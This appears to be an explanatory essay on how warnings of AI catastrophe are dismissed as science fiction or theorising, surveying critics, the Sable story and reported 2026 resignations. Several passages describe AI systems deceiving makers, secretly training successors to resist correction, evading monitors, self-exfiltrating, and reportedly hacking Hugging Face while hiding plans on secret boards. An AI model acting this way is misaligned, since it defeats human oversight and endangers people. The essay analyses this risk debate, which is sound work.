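# Why detailed accounts of AI catastrophe are dismissed as science fiction and abstract ones as theorising

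## The warning and the two dismissals it meets

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think that it could kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently unable to decide its own future. In 2023 business leaders and specialists, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, signed a one-line statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). Since then, critics have dismissed detailed accounts of how AI might end humanity as science fiction, and more general arguments as mere theorising.

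An *AI catastrophe* is an outcome in which AI causes human extinction, mass death or the permanent loss of human control over the future. The definition is broad because speakers often don't make clear which of these they mean. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, complained that people in AI safety use "existential risks" to mean very different things. Whether two people disagree can depend on which meaning they use. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but thinks disasters such as AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure are worth debating.

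### One claim at two levels of detail

A *general argument* is a case for AI catastrophe that rests on broad premises about capability, goals and control, and doesn't describe a particular course of events.

AI companies are trying to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and they may succeed. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system has the goals its makers intend, so its goals may differ from ours. More money, computing power and influence would help it reach almost any goal, and being switched off or rewritten would hinder it, so it would have reason to seek power and resist correction. People overseeing a system far more capable than themselves might not notice the problem in time, or might be unable to stop it. Humanity could then permanently lose control over the future, or die out because its survival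 interfered with the system's goals.

A *concrete scenario* describes a particular sequence of events through which AI catastrophe could happen. Here is an invented one that makes the same claim.

In March 2029 an AI company has its newest model design the next one, and the model secretly trains its successor to protect their shared goals from the company's corrections. The successor copies itself onto rented servers, earns money under false names, and pays a contract laboratory to make a new virus. The laboratory's managers think their client is a vaccine start-up. In October the virus breaks out in forty cities at once, and by the time investigators trace the order to an AI, too few people are left to find the copies and shut them down.

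The detailed account contains every step of the general argument. The secret training corresponds to the differing goals, the servers and the money to the search for power, and the late investigators to the failure of correction. The account adds the dates, the laboratory and the virus, which the general argument does not depend on.

With those details added, a listener can challenge specific steps in the claim. Someone who knows how contract laboratories check their customers can object that this one would have refused the order. An engineer can ask who keeps the rented servers powered once most of the workforce is dead. Neither finds anything as definite to test in the general argument, where the corresponding step is only that people might be unable to stop the system.

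A careful laboratory could stop the virus, but the virus is only one *route*, meaning one of several possible courses of events that would each end in AI catastrophe. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story, goes through the best known. One is nuclear war. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" bring about the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this could change if AI became part of the decision chain or broke into it. Another is a pathogen. In RAND's outline, attackers create new pathogens in a laboratory, deliver them to their targets and infect large populations in many places. This is close to the invented scenario above, except that humans plan and carry out the attack. A sceptic will object most to the step of replacing the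 human planner with an AI system.

The Associated Press also lists "misalignment", by which it means models that act without human authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight. Missiles and pathogens are means of killing people, whereas misalignment is a reason an AI system might use such means without being told to. It can lead to *loss of control*, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. A complete version of the scenario that most worries AI researchers needs both the reason and the means, and a listener may accept one but not the other.

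### The two dismissals

The *science-fiction dismissal* is the rejection of a warning because it resembles fiction or supposedly comes from it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the arguments for the worst cases "don't really hold water". He called them "sci-fi" and said they were enticing to "a certain childish style of thinking". Ball makes a milder version of the complaint in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describing the destruction of humanity by AI as a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

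The *theorising dismissal* is the rejection of a warning because it is abstract, speculative, untestable or silent on how the harm would happen. That covers several distinct faults, and critics do not always have the same one in mind. Josh Marshall, writing in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, objected to the numbers. Researchers were announcing their personal odds of human extinction, in what sounded to Marshall like a late-night dormitory conversation, when they had no framework for assigning odds to such a thing. (Marshall did not wave the warnings away on that account, and thought that the reflex "they're just trying to scare us" came too easily to critics on the left.)

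In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, the columnist Neil Steinberg objected that warnings about AI don't explain how it would kill people. Steinberg put the question to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which gave a general argument that an AI system bent on its objective would gather resources, prevent anyone from stopping it, and neutralise people who stood in the way. "Again, how?" wrote Steinberg. The first concrete scenario that had come to Steinberg's mind, also included in the column, was a joke in which a jealous doorbell camera calls in a nuclear strike on a rival device across the street.

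Other complaints often accompany these two. LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, suspects a motive, since talk of doom could help the large AI companies win regulations that they can afford and new competitors cannot. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, asks what anyone is supposed to do about it. Both complaints are reasonable. But a suspect motive is a reason to trust the person giving the warning less and doesn't make their argument wrong, and a danger is no smaller because nobody has proposed a remedy.

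### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and longest stage of making a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it a sham. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

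In the sentence that most people remember, Coxon wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the sentence. Strictly, he was reporting what his colleagues think. He gave his own forecast later, telling the BBC, in a remark LaBossiere quotes, that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future".

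Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), backed the testimony within hours. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also regarded the current risks as low, so the figure concerns future systems. It is one person's estimate and covers only extinction. Anyone who accepts it must put the chance of AI catastrophe at least as high, because catastrophe includes extinction and other outcomes.

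Zeteo gathered similar statements from others in the industry. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks of AI that improves itself. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI declined to give odds on literal extinction but saw a number of ways things could go badly. These statements are hard to dismiss as evidence that people inside the companies are sincerely afraid, but they are much weaker evidence that those people are right, and they contain very little about how anyone would die. Coxon's own description of the danger was a list of abilities, which amounts to the general argument with most of its steps missing. In a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, he wrote that there would soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything", able to transform any field overnight and to gather power and resources.

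Lambert supplied one of the missing steps in order to dispute it. In Lambert's reconstruction, people inside the companies reason that progress is already very fast and depends heavily on AI tools, which already surpass people in some fields, such as mathematics. They conclude that AI will do more and more of the work on its own successors until it surpasses people in every field that matters. Lambert replies that they underrate the human bottlenecks in building models and running organisations. They also assume that excellence at mathematics and programming will spread to intuition and creativity, where Lambert finds the models badly limited. Anyone can object to a premise in this way without a scenario or a view about fiction.

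Then one reply combined the two dismissals. After Coxon appeared on Anderson Cooper's CNN programme, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, responded with a post on 10 September. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted his account of what people at the companies believe, but did not accept that anybody had explained how AI would kill everyone. He argued that even if the machines are superintelligent and want to take over, one still has to think through how the two together would bring about the annihilation of the whole species. He had "never, ever" seen anyone from that camp address the question "with nuance and sophistication", and he wrote that Coxon had not done so either.

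The best attempt Marcus knew was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He allowed that it had a lot going for it "as a work of entertaining science fiction" and as a call to take AI risk seriously, but he found the part about how AI might actually extinguish humanity weak and unconvincing. Marcus thus complained that Coxon gave no account of the killing, and treated the book that did give one as science fiction.

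Marcus's post also disputes the general argument at several steps. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He denies that they are superintelligent yet, though he presumes that they eventually will be. He thinks the argument requires readers to suspend disbelief about whether people could simply unplug them. He also accuses those who warn of extinction of selling humanity short and of knowing nothing about how wars work, although they are asking everyone to imagine a war between people and machines. This last criticism concerns the details, and a concrete scenario is meant to invite criticism of that kind.

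Nor does he treat the subject as a joke. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, though not the statement on extinction, as CGTN reported. On the book itself his advice a year before the Coxon affair had been "Don't panic. Don't dismiss.", the line that opens Marcus, in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*

Hubinger and Marcus also disagree less than the headlines suggest. At its lower bound, Hubinger's figure leaves almost a 90% chance that AI will not have killed everyone by 2036, so a person could agree with him and still say that AI will probably not kill all humans by 2030. Marcus does disagree with Hubinger when he tells his readers not to worry about the scenario at all. But he concedes that superintelligence will probably arrive one day, so their disagreement is partly about dates.

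Coxon seems to have taken the demand for an account seriously. Later in September he wrote on X that he needed to "work on" explaining how AI would end humanity, and added, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios." The Associated Press printed the admission in the same story as Guerrero-Saade's verdict of "sci-fi", which suggests how a specific scenario might be received. If he keeps his warnings general, he will face Steinberg's question again.

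Marcus asked for a better account and did not claim that none could satisfy him. But if the two dismissals together ruled out every possible account, they would rule out a true warning as well as a false one. A wording that got past every sceptic would be no better, since it would work equally well for a danger that did not exist. Could any form of the warning pass both tests, and should one?

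## Working out what "science fiction" objects to

Guerrero-Saade and Marcus both used the label "science fiction" for accounts that they found unconvincing. Other critics use it for warnings that they think come at the wrong time, or from the wrong people. Anyone answering the science-fiction dismissal has to work out which complaint the critic has in mind, and there are at least five:

- *Origin*: the idea comes from films and novels.
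- *Plausibility*: the story needs technology, or steps, that nobody should believe in.
- *Precedent*: nothing like it has ever happened.
- *Distraction*: it draws attention from the harms that AI already does.
- *Industry*: it serves the companies that build AI.

The plausibility and precedent objections are about whether the warning is true. The distraction objection is about priorities and the industry objection is about motives, and a critic could be right about both even if the danger is real. The origin objection mostly affects how much weight to give the people who are worried, although it sounds like an objection to the truth of the warning.

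### Where the idea came from

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023), written soon after the one-line statement on extinction, begins by calling extinction at the hands of a superintelligence "a well-known Hollywood plotline", then quickly moves on to other arguments. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) makes much more of the connection to fiction. Grba argues that Arthur C. Clarke, Isaac Asimov, William Gibson and others have given several generations of engineers their ideas, and that this has made some concepts look respectable whether or not they are valid, while crowding out alternatives. Fiction about AI may supply metaphors for thinking about the human condition, but it can't supply forecasts, because writers produce it as drama for a popular audience.

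Grba then criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the modern debate, for describing how a superintelligent program might take over without explaining how one would arise. This is hard to reconcile with the book, which has a chapter on possible paths to superintelligence. Whether or not it is correct, Grba's objection is to a premise, and its strength doesn't depend on the existence of science fiction about robots.

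Some of the academic literature does read a little like a novel. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable proportion tied loss of control to an inner life, such as consciousness, sentience or moral feeling. One author expected AI to develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality". The general argument doesn't require an inner life, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. The finding therefore weakens those papers more than it weakens the wider case for concern, particularly as Bareis and colleagues left out the books and blogs where much of the debate takes place. They also didn't try to trace any assumption back to a particular story.

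Long before he co-wrote the book that Marcus disliked, Yudkowsky named the underlying mistake *generalising from fictional evidence*, which means treating an event in a story as though somebody had observed it. For example, one person suggests building a very clever AI, and another objects that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. The second person knows the film is fiction, but it comes to mind as an example and they reason from it as they would from a real case. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made the same mistake when he indignantly defended the abilities of a character in a Vernor Vinge novel, arguing that the man had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character wasn't real.

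Stories make bad examples partly because a novelist has to pick one course of events and fill in the details, whereas a forecaster can spread probability over many. Storytellers also choose events that are exciting. Bostrom observed that nobody makes films in which humankind suddenly dies out without warning, although that might be much more probable than a robot war that the humans win.

The scriptwriters of *The Terminator* had no information about the future of AI, so their choices don't make any event more or less likely. This counts equally against people who fear AI because they are picturing marching robots or a machine that hates us, and against critics who say the danger can't be real because it sounds like the film.

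The origin objection still has some force against testimony. If people fear extinction because they grew up reading about it, their fear is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, reports that he still meets students who say privately that they went into AI safety because of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. That is a reason not to be too impressed by how many people are worried, and to examine their premises instead.

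Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, listed the association with fiction, alongside alarmism, political polarisation and secrecy, as a way a society could fail to assess the danger. They worried that if planning for safer AI reminded people of entertaining stories, people might take it less seriously than it deserved. They also thought that sensational media reports had put some academics off the subject. They didn't measure either effect, but if they were right, the problem may partly sustain itself, because cautious scholars leave a topic that sounds like fiction to people who care less about how they sound.

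### Whether anyone should believe the steps

*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opens with the ending of the 2025 forecast *AI 2027*, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker puts the passage under the heading "Really? Really?" Many readers will share that disbelief, but we can't tell from it which step in the scenario is supposed to fail.

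In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and that the companies get round this by claiming their models will write better versions of themselves. Newport calls this a trope from the 1960s that lets people "somberly discuss sci-fi scenarios" without engaging with technical details. The idea's age is not a reason to reject it. The complaint about missing details is fair, but according to Lambert, people inside the companies think that AI tools are already speeding up the work.

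Richards and colleagues object to the later steps. They argue that AI relies on people for its electricity, chips, cables and buildings, and that a superintelligence would presumably know this and preserve us, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. It could do without us only if mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making were all automated. They wrote that robotics was developing far more slowly than software. Each move towards a fully automated economy would therefore be a *checkpoint*, when people could see the danger growing and stop.

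Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) criticise this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They doubt that checkpoints would help much once a superintelligence exists, because it would by definition be far better than people at planning and persuasion, and so would probably find a way to get what it needed. This reply relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. Anything that surpasses us at every intellectual task will surpass us at evading controls, but a sceptic can still ask how it would turn a plan into a working power station, and how long that would take.

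There is much less disagreement about earlier checkpoints. Swoboda and colleagues quote Pinker's older advice about a doomsday computer: "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one." Yudkowsky and Soares also want nobody to build one, but they differ from Pinker over whether humanity will refrain without a great deal of alarm and an international treaty.

### The story of Sable

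*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains both a general argument and a concrete scenario, so it is a good test of whether one can be wrong without the other. Alexander's review describes both at length. The book's first part argues that an AI ends up with a jumble of drives that happened to do well in training, rather than the goal its makers have in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who use contraception or join monasteries.

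They illustrate the point with Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users talking. A superintelligent Mink might cage people and make them chat all day. It might prefer artificial chat partners and have no use for people, or it might want strings of nonsense that trigger its sense of a good conversation more strongly than real conversation does. While it was weaker than its makers, it would behave nicely to keep them happy, and afterwards it would pursue what it wanted.

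The second part tells a story, offered only as an example. A company runs its new model, Sable, on all its processors at once to see whether it can solve some hard mathematical problems. A new technique makes Sable much cleverer the more processors it has. The company has forbidden Sable to improve itself and uses a smaller AI to monitor it, but Sable drifts into a way of thinking that lets it plan its escape. It manipulates the training process so that its new aim passes into the weaker model the company sells to the public.

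Copies of that model find one another and steal Sable's full program, which they run on computers rented with stolen cryptocurrency. They recruit human helpers, including some who think that Sable is their boyfriend. Sable still needs people to maintain the data centres, so it doesn't kill everyone yet. It releases a virus that feels like a slight cold and, a month later, gives each victim an average of twelve kinds of cancer. People give Sable vast computing power to look for cures, and let AI take over the work of the sick. Eventually Sable has enough computing power to make itself superintelligent. Once robots or nanotechnology can maintain its infrastructure, it no longer needs humans, and it either kills them or lets the waste heat from its factories boil the oceans.

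Marcus noted in 2025 that the physicist Max Tegmark had called the book "the most important book of the decade" while the *New York Times* had likened it to Scientology. Marcus thought the truth was somewhere in between. The most useful criticism of the story came from someone who shares much of the authors' worry.

Alexander thinks that any account of superintelligence will sound like science fiction, and that a good one should resemble *The Martian* more than *Star Wars*. He found this one "unnecessarily dramatic". Every twist, from the stolen cryptocurrency to the devoted boyfriends, gives the reader another chance to decide that the whole thing is crazy. (He had worked on *AI 2027*, which he holds up as the better model, so he was judging a rival.)

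Alexander also suggests why the story got that way. Twenty years ago, critics told Yudkowsky that nobody would be stupid enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet or let it near a factory. Alexander suspects that Sable has to earn its power through hacking and bioweapons because the story is still meant to answer those critics. He thinks people will simply hand power to AI, because that makes economic sense. The cancer virus also answers an objection. It explains how an AI that depends on people could stop depending on them, which is the step that Richards and colleagues find missing, but it also gives readers one more thing to disbelieve.

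His other, deeper complaint is about the technique that makes Sable so clever so quickly, which he calls a *deus ex machina*. Alexander expects many competing AIs to improve gradually over years, but in the story the technique produces a single AI that becomes dangerous all at once. The difference affects the argument as well as the plot, because gradual change would give people warnings and time to use them. Alexander puts the chance of disaster below 25% and guesses that the authors' institute puts it at 95 to 99%. Some of that gap comes from disagreement about sudden jumps, though he thinks the authors would expect humanity to waste the extra time anyway. A reader who rejects the technique can still accept that AI might kill everyone, but has less reason to think it almost certainly will.

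Alexander liked the argument itself much more. He thought the book explained misaligned goals remarkably well, though he wondered whether that was the step most people doubt. He would recommend it to ordinary readers as an introduction.

Other reviewers who took the danger seriously were divided too. The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* wanted the book to be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read. The reviewer in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had hoped to learn in detail how modern AI works and why experts fear it, and was disappointed. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* held that the only question that mattered was whether the central claim is correct. Kraus (2025) treated that claim as open in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* objected to welcoming the book on the grounds that anything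 that raises the alarm is good. Its reviewer wrote that "Details matter" and noted that even AI safety advocates who expect a superintelligence to seek world domination disagree about whether extinction would follow.

Marcus and Alexander both disliked the story but still disagreed about the argument. Marcus disputed it on separate grounds, while Alexander accepted a milder version of it.

### Whether anything like it has happened

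Richards and colleagues say that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the environment, and that none of these applies to AI "as it stands". They also reject the popular comparison of AI's threat to humans with humans' threat to less intelligent animals. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants altered the atmosphere and probably helped to destroy three-quarters of all species, many of which were presumably more intelligent than plants.

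This is a good reply to anyone who thinks more intelligent beings naturally exterminate less intelligent ones. But the plants changed the conditions that other species lived in without any plan or hostility, and Sable's factories might kill us all in the same way.

Alexander makes fun of the rule that nothing can happen for the first time, and points out that people who invoke it are often very worried about global warming. Human extinction also can't have a precedent, because nobody would be left to cite it. A lack of precedent should count for more at the earlier steps of a scenario. If AI systems never escaped from tests, worked together against instructions or hid what they had done, that would be evidence against scenarios that required any of these behaviours.

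In the summer of 2026 some of them did all three. According to *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in late July that several of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta then reported break-ins by their own agents. A month later, outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. The agents had planned the attack, and tried to cover it up, on secret message boards they had built. Futrelle writes that the investigators' 91-page report "reads like science fiction". Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind it, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

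Philip Ball (2026) gives a less alarming account in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He relays the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's point that the usual safeguards against hacking were off, and that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

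Both accounts can be right. The attack is a precedent for escape, coordination and concealment, but not for an AI that people try and fail to stop. It still weakens the argument from checkpoints, because that argument assumes people will notice when they reach one. OpenAI's engineers were not paying attention, and the scale of the attack took a month to come out.

Offering the incident as a complete answer would also be a mistake. When CNN asked Coxon how AI might lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face hack. Ball thinks the interviewer should have replied, "That's all you've got?" Coxon had described only how an extinction scenario might begin.

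### Whether it distracts from present harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. More than a thousand people signed it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied within days in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023). They matched each fear expressed in the letter with a problem they considered more real.

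The letter warned of floods of machine-made propaganda, while Narayanan and Kapoor worried about people trusting careless output. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. The letter asked whether we should automate away all the jobs, and Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to the workers who had filtered toxic text for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour. They answered the letter's fear of losing control with ordinary security holes, which could let someone hack an AI assistant and make it leak personal data, shut down systems or spread a worm across the internet.

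They used the label mainly to object to priorities. They accepted that people should think about the long term and did not claim to have shown that loss of control was impossible, but they complained that "sci-fi worries have sucked up the oxygen". Sarah Myers West, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, likewise said that the letter distracted from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat.

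The Hugging Face attack three years later could belong in either of Narayanan and Kapoor's columns. It was a security failure involving an existing model, which they had told people to worry about, but it also involved AI agents escaping their makers' control, which they had classed as science fiction.

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction objection as a formal argument to see whether it holds. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. The second is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.

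Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent in policy debates because they are already rich and powerful. California's governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed the one that dealt with catastrophic risk. They conclude that the objection is largely unsupported, though they allow that some trade-offs may exist.

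Their evidence is thinner than the tidy structure suggests. It consists largely of individual cases, search trends and one earlier analysis, and one of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. But the burden was on the people who said that attention was being lost, and they had not shown it either. (Survey experiments can test part of the claim directly.)

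Richards and colleagues make a stronger version of this argument. Governments can pass only so many laws in a year, and researchers can study only so many problems. Remedies can also conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models makes sense to somebody who fears an uncontrollable AI, but may be a nuisance to somebody who wants transparency or fears monopoly. Richards and colleagues therefore oppose making it a global priority to prevent extinction by AI, though they would let research on the risk continue.

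That conclusion depends on their belief that such an extinction is "extremely unlikely". If Hubinger is right that the chance is above 10% within a decade, limited attention is a reason to put extinction near the top of the list. The distraction objection can't establish how probable the danger is, and without knowing that, we can't tell which concern is distracting from the other. Alexander makes the simpler point that superintelligent AI and whatever else the critic has in mind could both be dangerous.

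Narayanan, at least, went on to dispute forecasts as well as priorities. Two months after the reply to the letter, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) then offered a rival forecast in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to be transformative in the way that electricity and the internet were, and they reject both utopian and dystopian visions that treat it as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. Events can count for or against this forecast.

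A review in Jotwell, a journal that recommends legal scholarship, quotes their reason for not looking further ahead. They reject a "fast takeoff", a sudden leap to superintelligence, and think people will be better placed to prepare if and when superintelligence arrives. They say that trying to predict computers during the first Industrial Revolution would have been futile. Preparing later is sensible if there will be time, but Yudkowsky and Soares deny that there will be.

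*AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, argues that events have already falsified, or soon will falsify, some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion. It concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them that a single product was a poor reason to change one's mind.

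### Whom it serves, and who counts as an expert

Narayanan and Kapoor also accused the letter of "criti-hype", which is criticism that exaggerates the power of the thing criticised and so helps to sell it. Ball makes the same point about the warnings of September 2026, suggesting that alarm might work as a kind of salesmanship because a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful. Ball also cites Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, who thinks that claims about existential threats may conveniently obscure real dangers, whether or not anyone intends it.

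Ball thinks that Coxon and Hubinger were both sincere, so this is a claim about who benefits, and the benefit is doubtful. Swoboda and colleagues observe that the tobacco and energy industries played down the dangers of their products, and that a company that talked up the dangers of its own would invite regulation.

Some of the industry's most forceful voices also want nothing to do with the warning. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three texts, one from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, one from a group concerned with present harms, and a manifesto by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI developed as fast as possible. Andreessen, they found, associates people who urge caution with outdated tropes such as Frankenstein and the Terminator. Here the science-fiction dismissal is itself serving the industry. (Bareis and colleagues, oddly, name Andreessen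 among those who helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policy.)

Oldenburg and Papyshev focus more on what the three camps share. They argue that each presents the future of AI as more or less fixed, which narrows what governments consider doing. Those who fear extinction want central control, Andreessen's side wants no regulation, and some critics of present harms come to think reform is hopeless. The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on one text per camp. It also fits the first camp badly, since people who call for an international halt and an "off switch" must think the future is still open.

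In October Ball published a second, broader attack, arguing that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". In Ball's view, the AI industry has set the terms of debate by drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. Ball adds that journalists then assume the people who make the technology must know best. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, for example, the interviewer's only response was "Wow. Oh my god." when Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, said that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

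Part of the objection is about blame. In September Ball complained that reports of the Hugging Face attack described a model that had "gone rogue", as if OpenAI were not responsible. That criticism of the reporting is fair, but a company can be entirely to blame for a system it can't stop, so assigning responsibility correctly doesn't make the system any safer. Mitchell's remark that the engineers could have turned the model off is relevant to the danger, because it is a factual claim.

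Ball's point about expertise is stronger. Nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at 10%, and a Nobel prize for work on neural networks does not make anyone an authority on extinction. Ball applies the same standard to optimists. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also has a Nobel prize, but Ball reports that people who develop drugs are unimpressed by Hassabis's forecast that all disease will end within a decade or so.

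People in the industry aren't necessarily less reliable than everyone else, despite the claim in the standfirst of the September article. Someone who has spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic is well placed to say what the models can do and how well the companies control them. But they have no special knowledge of epidemics, wars or power grids, which the end of the story is about.

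## Working out what "just theorising" objects to

People who dismiss the general argument as theorising make four different complaints: it describes no mechanism, it has no model or data behind it, nothing could refute it, and its probabilities are guesses. Steinberg made the first, wanting to know how AI would kill anyone, and Marshall made the last, wanting to know where researchers got their odds. An answer to one wouldn't have satisfied the other. Other critics ask for a mathematical model, or for an observation that could prove the argument wrong.

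Even if all four complaints were fair, they would show only that nobody has good grounds for being confident that AI catastrophe will happen. This is a serious problem for someone who is nearly certain of extinction, and a smaller one for someone who puts the chance at 5% and wants precautions.

### Whether it describes a mechanism

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) write that AI safety researchers mostly describe loss of control in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms". By *a priori* they mean reasoned from first principles instead of from observation. One of their examples is a version of the general argument that Yudkowsky gave in 2012. They object that such arguments show a catastrophe is conceivable but give no guidance on what to do about it. A reader could reasonably conclude that, unless AI takes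 over very abruptly, we can wait for clearer signs.

Dubber and Lazar do take danger from AI seriously. They focus on AI agents that armed forces might build for cyberwarfare, which they think could threaten critical infrastructure around the world. People would build these weapons on purpose, so nobody has to explain why an AI would turn against its makers.

Some of the vagueness comes from the word "control", which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out is often left undefined in work on the subject. Most definitions concern people's ability to constrain an AI system, but the paper also considers whether people control the things they ultimately care about, such as a reliable supply of food. People could lose control of their food supply if AI disrupted it badly enough, even if no AI gained control of anything. A sceptic who asks how a machine would come to rule the world may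 therefore be asking for more than the argument needs to show.

People usually answer "how, exactly?" with a comparison to chess. You can't predict Magnus Carlsen's moves, but you can predict that he will beat you. This shows that you can forecast an outcome without knowing the steps. But that prediction relies on knowing that Carlsen wants to win, that only one player can, and that stronger players have beaten weaker ones in many thousands of games. We don't know whether an AI would be playing against us at all, or what it would count as winning. The comparison supports the claim that we would lose a conflict with something far more capable than us, which few people dispute, but not the claim that there will be a conflict.

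An abstract account also gives a government little to act on. A government that knows only that humanity would lose to a superintelligence can refuse to let anyone build one, which is roughly what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. If it also thinks an engineered virus is the most likely route to catastrophe, it can tighten the checks at contract laboratories. A superintelligence might find another route, but a weaker AI, or a person using one, might not.

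Researchers have broken parts of the mechanism into pieces they can study. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists two requirements for the scenarios people usually discuss. Some AI systems must be able to undermine human control, and they must use that ability, either because somebody designed them to or because of a technical fault. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly separates capabilities from propensities, which are how often and why a system uses its abilities against its developers' wishes. In mid-2025 it judged that current capabilities were still too weak for loss of control, though the evidence for them was growing.

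Safety engineers also have methods for this kind of problem. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses one in which analysts treat an accident as a breakdown of control and look for the conditions that allowed it. Its case studies are about control systems with AI as one component, so they are closer to industrial accidents than to a superintelligence escaping.

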